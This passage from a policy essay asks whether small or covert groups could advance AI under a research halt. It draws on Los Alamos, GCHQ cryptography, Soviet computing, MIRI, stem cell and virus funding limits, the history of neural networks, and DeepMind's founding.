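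General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, wanted the same strictness inside the project. He called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and also thought it improved efficiency, because it made people "stick to their knitting" (quoted in Thorpe and Shapin). At first he planned to put the scientists in uniform. Several physicists whom Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, hoped to recruit refused to join a military laboratory, partly because they expected rank to stop people from criticising their superiors. Groves gave way but kept the right to militarise the laboratory later.

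By June 1943 Oppenheimer had set rules for sharing information at Los Alamos. Anyone who could work better with a written document could see it, and conversation was unregulated, though the staff were asked to think before they spoke. Scientists from every part of the laboratory could attend a weekly colloquium, where they heard about one another's work and were expected to offer suggestions outside their own fields. Groves complained that they discussed too much of the wider project. He and Oppenheimer compromised by admitting the scientists but not the technicians. Groves still banned discussion of other sites' engineering details and production schedules, although the laboratory needed that information.

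The old rules remained elsewhere in the Manhattan Project. The Nuclear Museum describes the openness at Los Alamos as an exception for its leading scientists. According to Thorpe and Shapin, the laboratory's remoteness made this openness possible, because the authorities could treat the whole site as a single compartment and guard its perimeter instead of every door inside.

Open discussion at Los Alamos was useful when plans changed. After the laboratory had to abandon its first plutonium design in 1944, it formed a new division to work on the replacement, using people from existing divisions. Someone who already knew what other groups were doing could presumably change jobs faster than someone who knew only one component. Isidor Rabi, a physicist who advised Los Alamos while working on radar, made a related point to the US Navy when it asked him for a device but wouldn't tell him what it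 was for. He wanted to hear about the Navy's needs first, since an engineer who knows the purpose can suggest something better.

Nobody ran a second Los Alamos with strict internal secrecy, so we can't say how much time the colloquium saved. Most of the praise for it comes from scientists who were also defending their independence from the army. Groves also had reason to want stricter secrecy. The Soviet spies Fuchs and Hall both worked at Los Alamos, and spies can learn more in a laboratory where people talk freely.

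A covert AI project would face the same choice under worse conditions. If everyone knows the whole plan, a single defector or whistleblower can reveal all of it. Dividing the staff limits what each person can reveal, but someone who notices a fault in a training run may then not know that a colleague changed the data the day before. Managers could reduce the risk of open discussion by keeping everyone at one guarded site. That is easier for a government at war than for a company or a university group, whose employees expect to go home in the evening.

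### A secret discovery in cryptography

For centuries, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this requirement. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps another that decodes it. In the 1970s two separate groups found ways to do this, one at GCHQ and one in American universities.

GCHQ developed public-key cryptography before academics did. James Ellis wrote a secret report in January 1970 arguing that it was possible, and in November 1973 Clifford Cocks described a workable method, essentially the one that academics later called RSA. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson described another, very similar to the method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in the United States in 1976. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* notes that Diffie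 and Hellman knew nothing of the British work, which GCHQ didn't disclose until 1997. GCHQ's claim to priority depends on papers that nobody outside could see at the time, but Schneier reports in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts consider it valid.

This is strong evidence that a small, hidden group can reach an important result before the outside world. But GCHQ's mathematicians could build on secret work from the United States and from their own colleagues. Schneier writes that Ellis was intrigued by an earlier idea, already classified by the American government, in which the receiver rather than the sender hid the message. The secret GCHQ paper *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* cites both Ellis and Cocks and compares its method with Cocks's.

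At GCHQ, nearly four years passed between Ellis's report and Cocks's method, although Cocks has said that he found the method within a day of hearing about the problem. Outside GCHQ, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA within about a year of Diffie and Hellman's paper. This is only one comparison, and luck may explain the difference, but it illustrates how isolation is likely to slow research. Someone who could solve a secret problem must first join the organisation and hear about it from a colleague, whereas a published problem can reach anyone who might solve it.

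Secrecy also made the method harder to trust. The GCHQ paper states that the method's security depends on nobody finding a good way to solve a particular mathematical problem. A small staff can search for years and miss a solution. After publication, mathematicians all over the world could try, and their failure gave users much better grounds for confidence. A covert AI project might have a similar difficulty if it developed a new training method and only its own staff could check it for flaws.

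The Department of Defense credits Diffie and Hellman's ideas as the foundation for most of the security protocols in regular use on the internet. GCHQ did much less with its discovery. Isolation may not be the main reason, since computers were expensive in the 1970s and an intelligence agency doesn't exist to sell products. The GCHQ paper also mentions the practical drawback that its method sent three bits for every bit of the message. A hidden AI project would have more reason to exploit its idea than GCHQ did, but would have to do all the development itself.

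### Copying IBM's computers

Soviet computer designers show what a large group can do with outside results but little access to the people who produced them. In the late 1960s, the Soviet government decided that its main family of civilian computers would be compatible with IBM's System/360, an American design announced in 1964. Until then, Soviet institutes had built several incompatible machines, some of them very good. Compatible machines could run a large stock of programs that others had already written and tested.

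The Soviet engineers could study IBM's manuals and software, but they couldn't telephone the designers when something didn't work. They still built working machines, which appeared in the early 1970s, but by then IBM had introduced its next family, the System/370. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed some of the best Soviet computers, had opposed the decision to copy IBM, and later critics blamed that decision for keeping Soviet computing behind.

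The critics may be right, but Soviet factories also had trouble making reliable components, and original designs would have needed those components too. The copying shows that a well-funded state can reproduce a complicated technology without its inventors' help. It also shows how copying can shape later research, because engineers who spend years making their machines behave like someone else's get less practice at designing their own. A covert AI project that based everything on an open-weight model would run the same risk.

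### Poor management as another explanation

The way leaders treat scientists might slow secret programmes more than isolation does. The political scientist Jacques Hymans makes this case in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). He notes that nuclear weapons programmes became slower and less successful after about 1970, even though the relevant science was better known by then. If missing knowledge were the main obstacle, later programmes should have had an easier time.

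Hymans attributes much of the change to which states were trying to build weapons. In his account, programmes do well when political leaders respect scientists' professional independence, and badly when leaders interfere, set impossible deadlines, and reward loyalty over competence. States with weak institutions are more likely to manage scientists badly. China succeeded under a very poor government, partly because its leaders protected the weapons scientists from political campaigns, whereas Iraq under Saddam Hussein spent heavily and failed.

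If Hymans is right, some of the delay attributed to missing contact in the know-how argument would have happened anyway. A well-run covert project could then be faster than we would expect from the historical average. But other pressures also slowed later programmes, including export controls, inspections and, in Iraq's case, an air strike. Their effects are hard to separate from those of management because a programme under threat may also become more authoritarian.

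Isolation and bad management can also make each other worse. In an open field, a scientist who disagrees with his director can publish his objection or take a job elsewhere, but a member of a secret project can do neither safely. Outsiders will also notice if a project in an open field keeps failing. Los Alamos is a counterexample, because its scientists had enough bargaining power to change the rules before they arrived.

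### A small team and a large field

A simple calculation illustrates how a project's size interacts with its access to outside results, though it is not a forecast. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power p, so that a team of n people moves at (n/N)^p times the speed of a field of N people. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed if p is 1 but helps less if p is below 1, for example because more people duplicate one another's work. Economists use a similar exponent in models of growth.

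The calculation assumes that all the researchers are equally able, have the same number of chips per person, and make steady progress. It also ignores research done by AI systems. The table compares a team of 100 with a field of 10,000. The last column shows how long the field would take to do ten years of the team's work.

| p | Team's speed as a share of the field's | What ten years of the team's work equals |
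|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | About five weeks |
| 0.75 | 3% | Almost four months |
| 0.5 | 10% | One year |
| 0.25 | 32% | About three years |

No reliable estimate of p exists for frontier AI research, and the answer is very sensitive to it. Lowering p from 1 to 0.5 makes the hidden team ten times as fast.

Now suppose the team can also read what the field publishes, and that half of the field's progress reaches it in a usable form. If none of that progress overlaps with the team's own work, the team moves at 51% of the field's speed when p is 1 and 60% when p is 0.5. The value of p hardly matters now because most of the team's progress comes from reading. The team keeps falling further behind the field, but it still advances quickly.

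Under a global halt, by contrast, there is little new to read, so the team's speed drops to 10% of the field's former speed at p = 0.5, and to 1% at p = 1. But the lawful field has stopped, so any progress puts the team ahead. If ordinary research cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, as in the estimate quoted earlier, a decade of hidden work would achieve a single threefold cut at p = 0.5, and a cut of only about 10% at p = 1.

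Hidden teams would not help one another much if each had to hide from the rest. Suppose a ban left 1,000 of the 10,000 researchers, the upper end of Scher's guess. If they worked together openly, they would move at about 32% of the field's former speed, assuming p were 0.5. If they were split into ten isolated teams of 100, each team would move at 10% of the former speed and would probably repeat many of the others' discoveries. Scher expects that some researchers might keep publishing for ideological reasons. Other hidden teams could learn from their papers, but the papers would also help investigators find the researchers who published them.

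How much isolation hinders a secret project would therefore depend partly on the rules of a slowdown. Plan A, unlike a ban, would give a hidden project plenty to read. The plan accepts that a newly discovered paradigm would reach such a project immediately. To limit the damage, it would steer companies towards improvements that spread less easily, such as large collections of practice tasks or algorithms that only work at great scale.

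If the assumptions are wrong, a project could move faster or slower than the table suggests. A hundred excellent people would do better than a hundred average ones. If experiments need scarce chips, the formula should measure effort in chips instead of people, and a project with many researchers but little compute would move more slowly. AI systems that do research could make a project's headcount almost irrelevant. The formula also treats progress as a smooth sum of everyone's work, which some people think is entirely wrong.

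### Whether one idea could be enough

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a small AI project could overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might be enough to build an AI that could improve itself, and that a small project that found them could take the lead very quickly. Hanson thought most innovation consists of many modest improvements spread over many organisations. He expected a capable AI to need a great deal of accumulated knowledge, and thought projects that traded and shared would outpace one that tried to do everything itself.

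Yudkowsky and Hanson later disagreed about AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the game of Go by playing against itself and soon surpassed programs trained on human games. Yudkowsky took it as a sign that a simple design could replace much accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that mastering one game is weak evidence of how complicated a general intelligence must be.

The basic design of language models is simple enough to describe in a short paper, and the same design can write programs, translate and answer legal questions. This fits Yudkowsky's view that general methods can be compact. But the models learn from text written by millions of people, and developers have improved them through many separate changes to data, training and hardware. The leading companies have also stayed fairly close in capability so far, which is more like what Hanson expected.

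Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain to understand future AI, revived the one-idea view in his 2025 *Foom & Doom* essays. He doubts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. The human brain learns new subjects without anyone designing a separate method for each, which he takes as evidence that a fairly simple and much more efficient learning algorithm exists. He expects that once researchers find and develop it, tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to train a superintelligence. A shortage of people who have run huge clusters would then hardly matter.

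That would remove much of the barrier to using the new algorithm, but a hidden group would still have to find it. Suppose progress depends on a single idea, every researcher has the same chance of finding it each year, and 10,000 researchers would take ten years on average. A team of 100 would then have about a 1% chance of finding it within a decade. Now suppose the rest of the field is looking in the wrong place, and 200 people looking in the right place would take ten years on average. A team of 100 looking there would have about a 39% chance of finding it within a decade.

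So the one-idea view implies that a small group is dangerous only if the group has some private reason to look where others aren't, or if few people are looking at all. Byrnes believes something like this is true now, because he thinks most of the field is too focused on language models. If he is wrong about where the answer lies, a small team following his advice would have worse prospects than the rest of the field.

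It is also hard to find an important idea that owed nothing to earlier ones. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, but the transformer's central mechanism, attention, had already appeared in published work on translation. Cocks and Williamson both started from Ellis's idea, and Ellis drew on a wartime American one. In each case a small group took the last step, and would have needed much longer to invent the earlier steps as well. Byrnes himself describes researchers reaching the new algorithm by experimenting with small models and publishing what they find.

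A halt that stopped such publication would therefore slow a one-idea project if several steps were still missing, but it would come too late if only the last step were missing, because the rest would already be published. Nobody can tell from the outside which situation we are in. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution about small projects, though it doesn't show that any particular one is likely to succeed.

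### MIRI's unpublished research

MIRI tried to do this kind of conceptual research in private. Its director at the time, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it decided to release them. MIRI was looking for ways to make advanced AI understandable and safe, but feared that some of its results might also help others build dangerous systems. Soares wanted researchers to be able to follow any line of thought without first asking whether it would be safe to publish.

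Under this policy, MIRI withheld its results from others, but its staff could still follow all the published literature and meet outside researchers. They mainly gave up criticism of their unpublished work and the chance that a stranger might solve one of their problems, as Rivest, Shamir and Adleman did for Diffie and Hellman.

In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported that the new research had largely failed and that MIRI's leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. The report doesn't establish that secrecy caused the failure. The research was speculative from the start, and plenty of equally ambitious projects fail while publishing everything. Outside criticism might have exposed the weak points sooner, or the problems might have been too hard for it to help. Most of the work remains unpublished, so outsiders can't examine it to find out.

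## How funding restrictions affect small groups

Research can stop for lack of money even when it is legal. The fifth premise of the know-how argument is that bans, funding cuts and professional norms keep experts away from restricted work. Funding cuts should matter most to small groups, because a large company or a government can usually pay for research out of its own budget. The effect of a cut depends on who has stopped paying and whether anyone else is willing and allowed to replace that funding.

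### Four funding barriers

People use "funding barrier" for at least four different things.

| Barrier | Money that stays open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A government stops paying for work that remains legal | Private, regional and foreign money | American limits on stem cell funding from 2001 |
| A law forbids people to finance the work | Foreign money, unless other countries pass the same law | American limits on investment in Chinese AI |
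| Investors and grant committees expect the work to fail | Any patron who disagrees with them | Neural networks around 2000 |
| The work costs more than a small group can raise | Gifts, partnerships and very rich backers | Training a frontier AI model |

A halt on AI research would combine several of these. Under the draft agreement described earlier, states could not fund the prohibited research, and Scher expects private investment to shrink as the legal and financial risks grow. No country has tried this with AI, so the best evidence comes from biology, where the United States has twice withdrawn public money from research that stayed legal.

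### The American limits on stem cell funding

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. Isolating them destroyed embryos, and Congress had forbidden federal spending on such work, so Thomson used money from Geron, a biotechnology company.

In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced a compromise. Federal grants could pay for research on existing human embryonic cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory), but not for making or studying new ones. Private, state and local money remained unrestricted. The compromise gave the field its first clear route to federal grants, but many scientists saw it as a restriction because they had expected more from the previous administration's plans. Most of the approved lines were also contaminated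 with mouse cells, which made them less useful for medicine.

The limits also made privately funded work more expensive, because a scientist with federal money for approved lines had to keep any work on new lines in a physically separate laboratory. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* quotes Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who was limiting his effort in the field because private funding meant raising the money and then setting up another laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Larger institutions could presumably spread those costs over more projects.

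Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much American research fell behind. They counted the later papers that cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from a June 2001 government review. For comparison, they used 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields had begun growing quickly in the United States in 1998 and seemed equally exciting, but the policy affected only stem cell research.

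The calculation compares the ratio of American to foreign follow-up papers in stem cells with the same ratio in RNA interference. Suppose both ratios were 1 to 1 before the policy. If the ratio stayed at 1 to 1 for RNA interference but fell to 0.41 to 1 for stem cells, the estimated American shortfall would be 59%. Furman and colleagues made this comparison statistically, allowing for each paper's age and usual citation rate.

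Furman and colleagues estimated a shortfall of about 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002–2003 and 29% in 2004–2007. By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant. The shortfall in 2001 is odd because Bush announced the policy in August, and research usually takes six months to a year to reach print. They think uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged scientists. If so, scientists may avoid a subject when they only suspect that its funding will disappear.

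Researchers at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those elsewhere recovered only in part. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers written jointly by American and foreign scientists fell only in 2001. State governments also helped, but only after the recovery had begun. New Jersey, the first state to pay out research grants, did so in December 2005.

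One of the study's checks makes the size of the effect less certain. When Furman and colleagues compared embryonic stem cells with other stem cells, they found a significant American decline only in 2002–2003. They distrust this comparison because laboratories could switch between the two kinds, but switching would have added American papers to the comparison group, which should have made the decline look larger. Perhaps the policy discouraged stem cell research in general, or American stem cell research was losing ground for some other reason.

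### A second study and its different answer

In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues found no significant overall effect. They searched a large database for all papers on the subject instead of following citations to a few, and found 1,847 published up to 2010. They also divided other countries into those with flexible policies, such as Britain, Israel and South Korea, and those where law or culture constrained the research, such as Germany, Italy and Japan. The table shows each group's share of the world's papers.

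| Where authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues also found that American research lagged at first, but they found only 42 papers worldwide in the field's first five years, so an early lag barely affects the total for the decade. They also credited each joint paper to every country involved, and almost 30% of the American papers had foreign co-authors. Together, the studies suggest that the limits delayed American research by a few years and changed who did it and where, but didn't reduce it much in the long run.

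By contrast, scientists in the constrained countries produced about a quarter of the papers in the comparison fields but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. Many of these countries had banned at least some of the stem cell work, so a ban seems to hold research back more than a loss of central funding does. But the category also includes countries where the public disapproved of such research, and the study can't separate the effect of the bans from the effect of public disapproval.

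The American policy had its clearest effect on the work it targeted most directly, the creation of new cell lines. Vakili and colleagues cite a study by Moon and Cho that found the American share of this work fell by about 6% relative to its share of the whole field. Foreign scientists partly filled the gap, and some researchers in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance gave them a chance to make a difference in the field. Governments considering a limit on AI research might expect a similar response from any country that didn't join.

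In the United States, the money that replaced federal grants went to a few places. States spent $250 million on the research in 2007, and California accounted for 30% of the country's papers. After about 2007, output rose sharply in states that had started funding the research early and declined in states that never funded it. A small group's prospects therefore depended a good deal on which state it was in, as well as on its university's reputation.

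### The pause on virus research

On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government stopped new federal funding for some experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. The pause covered work that researchers could reasonably expect to make these viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape and start a pandemic, while supporters wanted to learn which natural mutations to watch for.

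Like the stem cell policy, the pause did not restrict private funding. Officials only asked researchers who had private funding or were already spending federal grants to stop voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could also exempt work judged urgently necessary for public health or national security. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, the announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed.

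The government expected to finish its review within a year, but the pause lasted more than three. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that 10 of the 21 stopped projects eventually received money through exemptions. These numbers don't show whether the other 11 teams found other backers, changed subjects or waited. Without a comparison like the one for stem cells, we can't say how much research the pause prevented.

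A small group that depends on one grant after another may not survive a three-year pause in funding. If its members take other jobs, the group loses whatever they knew how to do together, and later funding won't immediately restore it. The pause also affected foreign groups that depended on American money. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in the Netherlands, had to put approved proposals on hold and hoped to resubmit them afterwards. A country that pays for a large share of a field can therefore limit research in other countries.

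The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the government replaced it with a review of each proposal. According to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), scientists first score a proposal on its scientific merits alone, and senior officials then review any that might create or use an enhanced pandemic virus. Like the pause, this review applied only to people who wanted government money. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, thought the moratorium should have continued and also covered private funding.

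Both policies were fairly precise about what they wouldn't fund. One set a date by which a cell line had to exist, and the other named three kinds of virus. A restriction on AI research would be harder to define. Sotala and Yampolskiy report Goertzel's objection that there is no clear division between AI for particular tasks and AI with general abilities. A researcher who loses a grant for general-purpose training methods might describe nearly the same project as research on medical images.

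### The Lighthill report

AI researchers have lost public funding before, though because of disappointing results rather than concerns about danger. In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, to assess the field. His report, published in 1973, divided the field into three parts. He approved of advanced automation, which had practical uses, and of computer models of the brain, which could help biologists. He was scathing about the work meant to connect these two areas, including general-purpose robots.

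Lighthill's main technical complaint was what he called the combinatorial explosion. A program that plans by trying every possible sequence of actions soon has too many to try. With ten choices at each step, a ten-step plan has ten billion possible versions. Programs that did well on toy problems therefore failed on realistic ones, and Lighthill saw no general solution.

After the Council cut its support, serious work continued at only a few British universities. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, the government's response to a Japanese computing project. Lighthill's report may be only partly to blame for the lost decade. The historian Jon Agar has shown that the Council gave Lighthill some direction before he began, so its officials may already have doubted the field.

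Geoffrey Hinton was a doctoral student at Edinburgh, the centre of British AI, when the report came out. He was working on neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples, and few people around him thought they had a future. He finished his doctorate after Britain cut AI funding, but couldn't find a suitable job there and moved to California in the late 1970s, where he continued his research.

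### Neural networks out of fashion

Neural networks had already lost favour in the United States. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that the simplest kind could not learn certain basic patterns. Networks with more layers could learn them, but nobody had a good way to train such networks at the time. Interest revived in 1986, when Hinton and two colleagues popularised an efficient training method. It faded again in the 1990s, as other methods were easier to analyse and often worked better on the small datasets of the time.

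The main obstacle to neural network research was the reluctance of funders, reviewers and students; no law prohibited it. Researchers who continued had to find institutions that would tolerate them. Yann LeCun built networks at Bell Labs that read handwritten cheques. Yoshua Bengio worked at the University of Montreal, and Geoffrey Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.

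In 2004 CIFAR agreed to fund a programme on neural computation, with Hinton as director and LeCun and Bengio among its members. The programme cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which is very little for a whole field. Much of its value came from regular workshops, where otherwise scattered researchers could discuss unfinished work with others who took it seriously. CIFAR also didn't expect a product within a year or two.

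In 2006 members of the group published a better way to train networks with many layers. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won a well-known image recognition contest by a wide margin, with a network they had trained in under a week on two chips made for video games. Large companies soon began hiring people from the group.

CIFAR could support a neglected group on a tiny budget because others paid for nearly everything else. Universities paid the professors' salaries, and research councils supported many of their students. The contest's organisers had collected and labelled more than a million images, and the games industry had paid to develop the chips. Without these contributions, the same budget would have supported perhaps three or four people.

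Although the group was marginal, its members still published, taught, attended the main conferences and knew exactly which rival methods they had to beat. A covert project with the same budget would have to do without most of this. This history is also about researchers who turned out to be right. Others with equally unfashionable ideas presumably lost their funding and left, and historians have had less reason to look for them.

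We also can't tell how much sooner neural networks would have succeeded with generous funding. The network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 needed chips and data that didn't exist in 1990. Money might have produced the data earlier, but probably not the chips, so at least some of the delay came from waiting for other industries.

### When compute costs too much

A small group can still afford many AI experiments, but not the largest training runs. The draft agreement gives a price of $500,000 for sixteen H100s, or about $31,000 each. At that price, eight H100s cost $250,000 and would have been enough to develop about half of the innovations in Barnett's sample. A hundred thousand would cost more than $3 billion, excluding the building and electricity.

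Some small groups have got round a lack of funding by using donated computing. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on an internet chat service who wanted to build an open version of OpenAI's new model, GPT-3. They had some technical skill but no money for the chips this required. Google's programme of free computing for researchers supplied the chips for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters released in 2021. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, then provided 96 Nvidia A100 chips for a model with 20 billion parameters, which the group released in February 2022.

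Those 96 older chips have the combined rated speed of about thirty H100s, almost twice what the draft agreement would leave unmonitored. The volunteers never trained a model as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. But the donated compute let them learn to train large models without working for a leading developer, and several later joined or founded AI companies. A covert project couldn't easily ask for donated compute, because donors usually want to know what they are supporting and often want credit for it.

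University researchers now face the same barrier. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions, and about two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three out of five or lower. They also found that academics can do more than they often assume. EleutherAI had trained a model with a billion parameters on 64 chips in three days. The team could train the same model on four chips in 18 days by using the hardware more efficiently.

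A patient group can sometimes make up for a lack of money by taking longer. This works for a model of that size, but a model that needed a thousand times as much computation would take the four chips almost fifty years.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reviewed 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 of their first authors. Papers that used more compute tended to receive more citations. This correlation doesn't show that compute made the research better, since strong groups also attract more funding. The survey may understate the problem because it reached only people who had published in the field, and would have missed anyone who changed subjects for lack of chips.

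High costs push small groups towards research they can afford, such as studying how an existing open-weight model works or adapting it to a particular job. This may suit a government that wants to slow frontier research, since the researchers stay employed and in public view. But nobody designed the cost barrier for that purpose, and it falls each year as cheaper chips and more efficient methods let the same budget buy a more capable model.

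### American money and Chinese AI

The United States has also restricted private finance for AI abroad. Under rules that took effect on 2 January 2025, Americans may not make certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI for military or mass-surveillance use, or that train any model with more than 10^25 operations. They must report investments in companies that train models with more than 10^23 operations. The rules exempt most purchases of publicly traded shares. Congress voted in December 2025 to put similar restrictions into law.

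American investors were once important to China's AI industry. They took part in 17% of investment deals in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They also provided advice and contacts, which was part of the government's reason for restricting their investments. An experienced investor's introductions to engineers and customers could be worth more to a young company than the money.

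The effect of the rules themselves is hard to detect. Political tension, Chinese regulation and a weaker market had been reducing American venture investment in China for several years before the rules took effect in January 2025. Investors had also known since August 2023 that the rules were coming, so some of the earlier fall may have been a response to them. A simple comparison of investment before and after January 2025 could therefore overstate or understate the rules' effect.

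DeepSeek's example suggests that funding restrictions may have a limited effect. It developed V3 and R1 with money from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund with the same founder, and didn't depend on American venture capital. Other Chinese developers have drawn on large domestic technology companies and local governments. The rules probably matter more to a start-up without such backers, but that start-up is also less likely to train a model above 10^25 operations.

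### Where a funding cut works

These cases suggest that cutting funds slows expensive work most, at least when few other funders can replace the money. They don't support the broader claim that cutting funds stops dangerous work. A company working openly that needs billions of dollars for chips has to persuade banks and shareholders, who will worry about breaking the law. It can't easily replace them with a few sympathetic donors, and payments of that size are hard to hide.

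Cheap algorithmic research is much harder to stop by restricting funding. A wealthy individual could buy eight H100s, and a few engineers could live on savings while they used them. A ban on financing would still deter most ordinary donors and employers, and it might stop people who weren't very committed. It would do little to stop someone willing to pay for the work alone. However, that person would need more money to test a promising idea at scale, and might then have to approach somebody who could report it.

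Funding restrictions should affect state-backed projects least, because the government that would have to enforce the restrictions is also funding the projects. Other governments can refuse to sell that government chips or lend it money, but they can't cut a project's budget. Soviet and Iraqi weapons scientists, for example, were funded by their own governments. Financial controls are more useful for finding a state project than for stopping it, since investigators can look for unexplained payments for chips, electricity or staff.

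Funding can also draw people away from restricted work. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe McGinnis's proposal that governments fund research into safe AI instead of regulating the field. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested an organisation that would back several safety teams and drop those that made no progress. Neither proposal would stop a determined group, but together with a funding cut they might give its potential recruits other work. After the stem cell limits, researchers could move to well-funded related work, such as research on adult and animal cells.

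### Whether the work moves to less careful funders

A government that stops funding research can no longer set conditions on it through grants. Private backers might then support the same work with less supervision. In 2025 several American companies announced plans to develop gene editing for human embryos. They aim to prevent inherited disease, but any mistake could pass to later generations. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui caused an outcry when he announced the first babies born from edited embryos.

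One of the companies, Preventive, has raised about $30 million, with backing from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Cathy Tie co-founded another, Manhattan Genomics. Federal money can't pay for research that destroys embryos, and Congress has also barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive had looked at countries where such work might be legal, including the United Arab Emirates.

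This fits the worry about displacement quite well. Private investors are funding work that public funders won't, and a company may be able to take the final step abroad. But the restrictions don't explain the timing. In the mid-1990s, Congress first barred federal money for research that destroys embryos. These companies appeared about thirty years later, after gene editing had become cheap and some technology investors had taken an interest in reproduction. Those investors might have put money in even if public grants had been available.

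It is also unclear whether the new funders are less careful. Preventive says it will spend years on safety research, publish its results and not proceed if it can't show that editing is safe. Outsiders can't yet check whether it will do this, and investors may become impatient. But private funding doesn't always mean weak supervision. Harvard's privately funded stem cell researchers worked inside a university with its own rules and a reputation to protect.

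The effect of funding restrictions on small groups depends largely on whether the rules cover only certain funding or the research itself. The American virus reviews of 2014 and 2017 applied to federal grants, so a privately funded laboratory could avoid them. In May 2025 an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous virus research, but it also asked officials for a strategy to limit such research when it is not federally funded. A rule that covered AI research regardless of its funding source would close the same gap, but enforcing it would require finding the small groups that no longer needed to apply for grants.

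## How professional norms exclude, deter and expose

Research can be legal and well funded and still damage the career of the person who does it. Colleagues may refuse to write papers with her, reviewers may reject her work, and departments may decline to hire her. A professional norm is a shared expectation that researchers enforce through these penalties and a loss of standing. Laws work through inspectors, courts and fines, and they bind even people who don't care what other scientists think of them.

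The fifth premise of the know-how argument relies on both law and professional norms. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a scientist who breaks the law usually loses her reputation too, and investigators depend on colleagues willing to report her. Norms alone have less power over a covert project than over a university. Someone who works in secret has already given up publication and public standing, and a government can offer other rewards, such as high pay, medals and the respect of others on the project. Norms matter most while the project is still trying to hire scientists.

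### General AI on the fringe

Norms can keep people out of a field that nobody considers dangerous. In the 2000s most AI researchers worked on particular tasks, such as recognising speech, and many thought it unserious to aim at artificial general intelligence. Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term, has said the subject used to be on "the lunatic fringe", according to Google DeepMind's podcast. As a young software engineer, he estimated a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He told TIME in 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had themselves spent years working on unfashionable neural networks, had thought this forecast "pretty crazy" until they changed their minds that year.

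People who wanted to build general AI partly avoided the stigma by meeting separately. They held their own research conference, first at the University of Memphis in 2008, and some attended the Singularity Summit, a California gathering for people who expected machines to overtake humans. Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009, and they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman the next year.

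According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the 2010 summit, mainly because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded it. A *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, on the blog Millicosm, adds that Legg took Hassabis there and that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel. Thiel became Hassabis's first large investor, contributing £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised. He was comfortable investing partly because the idea was so contrarian, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of the same history, although that stigma presumably put off other investors. The LessWrong review adds that by late 2012 he declined to invest more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream.

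It may also have helped with hiring. Legg would talk to job applicants about how soon general AI might arrive and what could go wrong, to see how they reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Anyone who joined after that conversation was unlikely to leave out of embarrassment. Many recruits came from Europe, where Hodson suggests they were less visible to Google and Facebook. DeepMind also offered them interesting work without the pressures of a university career.

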